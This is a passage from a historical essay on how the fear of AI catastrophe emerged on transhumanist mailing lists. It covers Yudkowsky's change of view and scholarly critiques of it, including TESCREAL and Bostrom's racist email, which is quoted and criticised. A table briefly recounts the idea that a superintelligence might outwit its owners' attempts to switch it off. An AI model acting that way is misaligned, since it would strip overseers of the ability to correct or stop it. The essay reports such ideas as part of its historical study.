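Most of the people who had argued on the two lists moved elsewhere within a few years of "Collective Volition". The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, according to the website Globaia, although its mailing list continued. Late that year Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing on a new blog, Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community site where readers could also post. Convenience played a part for at least one SL4 member, who recalled taking an argument to Overcoming Bias because he thought many potential readers would not bother to subscribe to a mailing list.

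In March 2011 another member proposed formally closing SL4 and got only a few replies, which disagreed. He then posted figures that put LessWrong's activity at about a thousand times SL4's, and later unsubscribed. People on LessWrong cared more about saving the old messages than about the list. Wei Dai offered to load them into Google Groups if somebody sent him the original mailbox file, but the copy on offer was a set of web pages. The member who wanted to close the list doubted that anyone would keep paying for the web address and guessed that the site would be gone by 2030.

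### A mistake and its correction

In 2008, Yudkowsky described the change on Overcoming Bias as an error about intelligence and goodness that he took years to correct. The posts belong to a long series on how to reason well, and he used his younger self as a bad example. He may have simplified the story a little, because a mistake with a clear cause is easier to teach from than several years of half believing two things. But he did include the half-believing, and messages from the time confirm the early part of his account, though they hardly confirm the final break.

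A memoir can show what one person found convincing, but it does not explain why Leitl was worried before Yudkowsky was, or why More, who had heard many of the same arguments, still did not share the worry in 2004.

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then running SIAI, looked outside the lists for the origins of the arguments. He compiled a timeline of ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, ending with Vinge's essay. Several of these ideas closely resemble what people said between 1996 and 2004.

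| Year | Author | Idea in the timeline | Later counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Samuel Butler, novelist | Machines will take over from people, who should give them up | Joy, 2000 |
| 1970 | Good | Switching off a superintelligence may fail because it outwits its owners, so its motives matter most | Yudkowsky against Lorrey, 2000 |
| 1974 | Versenyi, philosopher | A robot is perfectly safe only if its makers know all human purposes, present and future | Yudkowsky, 2004 |
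| 1982 | Good | People may have to build a superintelligence first and then ask it about ethics | Yudkowsky, 1996 |
| 1988 | Moravec | People may need to rush towards AI, in spite of the danger, to deal with other dangers | Yudkowsky, 1998 |

Others had therefore published versions of the arguments for both hope and worry long before Yudkowsky made them. Good published his argument for worry first and a more hopeful one twelve years later, the opposite of Yudkowsky's order.

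A timeline can show who published an idea first, but not that anyone on the lists had read it. If the arguments were available all along, their availability doesn't explain why someone found them convincing in 2003 but not in 1996. Muehlhauser hoped his history would counteract hero worship by showing how many people contributed to the ideas. One reader replied that it did not seem to help anyone decide what to do now. Muehlhauser left the list's own discussions, which he credited with many important new ideas, for a possible later post.

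### Stories about the future, and institutions

Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, treats transhumanists as political thinkers. In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), whose title borrows from Yudkowsky's essay, she finds three kinds of posthuman future in mainly American sources since the 1960s. Each involves a different liberal idea of who or what makes history. In the future she calls Promethean, it is an individual whom technology frees from all limits. In the spontaneous future, it is a market that orders scattered knowledge, and in the scalar future, it is a rational sum of everyone's interests over the long term.

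More's principles include both the self-transforming individual and the market. "Collective Volition" is much closer to the rational sum. On this reading, libertarians such as Rovner, who argued with Yudkowsky in 2004, disagreed with him about which agent to trust to bring about the future, as well as about the size of the danger. The scheme sorts such positions well, but it can't be used to determine whether a person came to trust a different agent because of the danger or noticed the danger after that change.

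Another of Taillandier's essays, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, covers transhumanist visions from utopias to warnings of catastrophe. She connects the concern with existential risk to a wish to preserve intelligence and civilisation. That wish fits the change in Yudkowsky's views rather well. In 1998 he was prepared for humanity to die giving birth to something greater, but by 2004 he wanted a machine to act on humanity's wishes.

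Bell and Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), describe a change in politics, using the published writings of More and Bostrom and the archive of the Extropians list. More rejected all formal political organisations, even libertarian parties. In 1998 Bostrom and other Extropians founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make room for other political views. Bostrom later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, from 2005 to 2024. His idea of existential risk gave governments a role. He thought states had to cooperate to prevent such a disaster, because companies are unlikely to profit now from preventing it. In 2002 he argued that the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides national sovereignty.

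(The article's reference for a list message of 1998 names both Bostrom and "Tom Morrow", which was Tom Bell's pen name. Possibly one of them was quoting the other. Messages full of quoted passages are easy to attribute to the wrong person.)

This is a good explanation of why Bostrom and More recommended different things, but it fits other members less well. Samantha Atkins wanted everyone to prevent an AI that saw people only as raw material, but she also opposed giving the public authority over AI. Yudkowsky came to expect disaster by default but kept opposing regulation. In 1998, seven years before there was an institute at Oxford, Bostrom had urged Yudkowsky to build moral drives into superintelligences.

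In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues focus more on how the worry became a research field. An epistemic culture is, roughly, the set of habits by which a community decides what counts as knowledge. They trace the origins of three ideas that brought several communities together: existential risk, AI safety and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has). They then examine how people developed these ideas and spread them through web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prizes.

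Hibbard's later career is a small example of how a prize can bring a critic into a field. He had been arguing with SIAI for nine years when it gave a prize to his paper on unintended behaviour and made him a research associate. The prize can't have caused the change in his views, since he had already written the paper.

These mechanisms only work if somebody is already worried, so they explain why the worry later spread better than why a few people had it in 2003. The same is true of money. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue in their introduction to the journal issue containing the study that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. The lists had no money on that scale. The one donor mentioned in Yudkowsky's memoir pushed him towards caution, apparently without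 knowing it.

### Was the worry good publicity?

A less friendly explanation is that transhumanists began to talk about safety because it made their project respectable. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls this method inoculation, meaning that a project admits its flaws early so that critics can do it less harm. She argues that by the late 1990s the Extropians' libertarian politics and boundless optimism had become a liability to members who wanted academics and officials to take them seriously. Her best evidence is a 2002 strategy paper in which the sociologist James Hughes advised transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make the new technologies safe and distribute them fairly.

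Hughes's paper is good evidence that at least one leading transhumanist saw a political advantage in safety. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued about the values of superintelligences in 1998, and the threads of September 2000 were almost entirely about the same subject. Yudkowsky also admitted his mistake to fellow enthusiasts, shortly after telling them that talking to outsiders might only get the project shut down, so publicity seems an unlikely motive.

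Some of the published texts Gleiberman relies on also support a different explanation. She quotes SIAI's 2002 appeals to donors, which presented smarter-than-human AI as a direct way to solve cancer, AIDS and world hunger, and called the singularity the most effective means the institute knew of doing good. She reads the appeals as transhumanism presented as humanitarianism. They are also evidence from the time for Yudkowsky's 2008 account, in which the institute was still enthusiastic in 2002.

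Her stronger point is that the people who warned about these technologies also wanted them. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which she discusses at length, shows how the two attitudes fit together. He concluded that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put preventing disasters ahead of hurrying. He still thought delay mattered, estimating that settling our local supercluster of galaxies one second sooner would make room for more than 10<sup>29</sup> additional human lives. But a disaster could prevent all future lives, not just one second's worth. Suppose, for illustration, that the settled galaxies would support life at a steady rate for a billion years. Each year of delay would then lose a billionth of the total, so lowering the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would save as many lives, on average, as avoiding ten million years of delay.

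The calculation supports caution only for people who think caution works. If nobody can affect the risk, only speed can be improved, so one should hurry. Yudkowsky started from a different moral theory, but his view changed in roughly this way between 1998, when he thought the makers of a superintelligence could not change where it ended up, and 2003, when he thought nearly everything depended on them. So Gleiberman is right that a person could go from enthusiasm to worry without giving up the future they wanted, but that doesn't mean the worry was insincere.

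She also objects that these writers call superintelligence inevitable, and so avoid asking whether to build it at all, yet say it would be a tragedy if humanity never did. The objection applies to Bostrom, who said as much in 2015, but it no longer fits Yudkowsky so well, since he later called for an indefinite pause.

### One ideology in two moods

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the values behind the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a much earlier common origin, the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century (Gebru and Torres 2024). They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven linked sets of beliefs: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here is close to extropianism, rationalism means the community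 that formed around Yudkowsky's later writing, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability, and they urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI.

In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces both the "boosters" and the "doomers" of AI to these beliefs. Torres often uses Bostrom to show how the beliefs connect. At the event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres described him as a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, anticipates the singularity and is a close colleague of Goertzel's.

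Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* describes the Extropians as a "digital village" of about a hundred people, names nine or ten who became well known, from Moravec to Assange, and says that together they developed a transhumanist worldview. But picking members by their later fame makes the mailing list look like the source of whatever they became famous for, even though most of the people in its archive founded nothing.

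DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* sets out to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Why some of the people who wanted AGI came to fear it is a different question. Shared beliefs alone cannot answer it, because the people who came to fear AGI held many of the same beliefs as those who did not.

Brennan makes a similar point about the present in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Brennan accepts that the two men share many assumptions, such as that human minds are not special and that the future will soon become very strange, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all, when many people worry about AI without being transhumanists.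 Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts, such as whether AI could drive humanity extinct within thirty years.

The old messages mostly support Brennan on this point. In 2000, More complained that holding back meant complicity in death, which is very close to Andreessen's complaint. The same year, Leitl, who read the same list and used the same vocabulary as More, was proposing to confine AI research to sealed buildings.

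Brennan goes too far, though, in saying that philosophy had little to do with the change. Even when people agree about the facts, those who multiply small chances by the number of lives at stake will find a small danger much more alarming than those who don't. Yudkowsky did this multiplication in 2001 when he compared a superintelligence with a traffic controller.

Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres and Yudkowsky therefore support similar policies, though their values are nearly opposite.

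### What members wrote about race

In January 2023, *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* (Gault and Pearson, 2023) reported on a message that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians list in the mid-1990s. In it he wrote "Blacks are more stupid than whites", said he liked the sentence and thought it was true, and used a racial slur. Bostrom apologised on his website. According to Vice, he said he had heard that somebody was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material to spread.

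He was not the only member to write such things. According to Globaia's summary, Gebru and Torres cite messages from 1996 in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence, and others in which members worried that the media would call transhumanists racists or neo-Nazis. That worry was about the movement's reputation and does not show that those members disagreed with such views. The official line was different, and Bell and Taillandier quote More in 1991 welcoming the fact that people had begun to question "racism, sexism, and other forms of irrational behaviour".

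These messages show directly what some influential members were willing to tell the others when subscribers understood the list to be private. They do not show how many readers agreed, or how many left because of them.

A week after the news, Biopolitical Philosophy's *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023) complained that Vice had treated the message as a fact about Bostrom and said too little about transhumanism, which the blog considers a eugenic worldview. That view has some historical support. Bell and Taillandier begin their account with the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, who both advocated eugenics in the 1920s. But Haldane also attacked mainstream eugenicists for using obsolete biology to justify racial and economic inequality, so views on eugenics differed even within the early tradition.

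The closest link to the fear of AI is in Bostrom's own work. Gault and Pearson note that he has listed "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people might have more children than more intelligent ones, as a threat to humanity's future. But his arguments about superintelligence, including the one about the paperclip machine, do not depend on that idea.

Eugenics may explain the enthusiasm for AI better than the worry about it. In 1998 Yudkowsky ranked minds by intelligence and sided with the more intelligent ones, even against his own species. That is a reasonable place to look for traces of the old habit of ranking people by intelligence. By 2003 he no longer believed that a more intelligent mind was a better one, and he could not have become so afraid of AI without giving up that belief.
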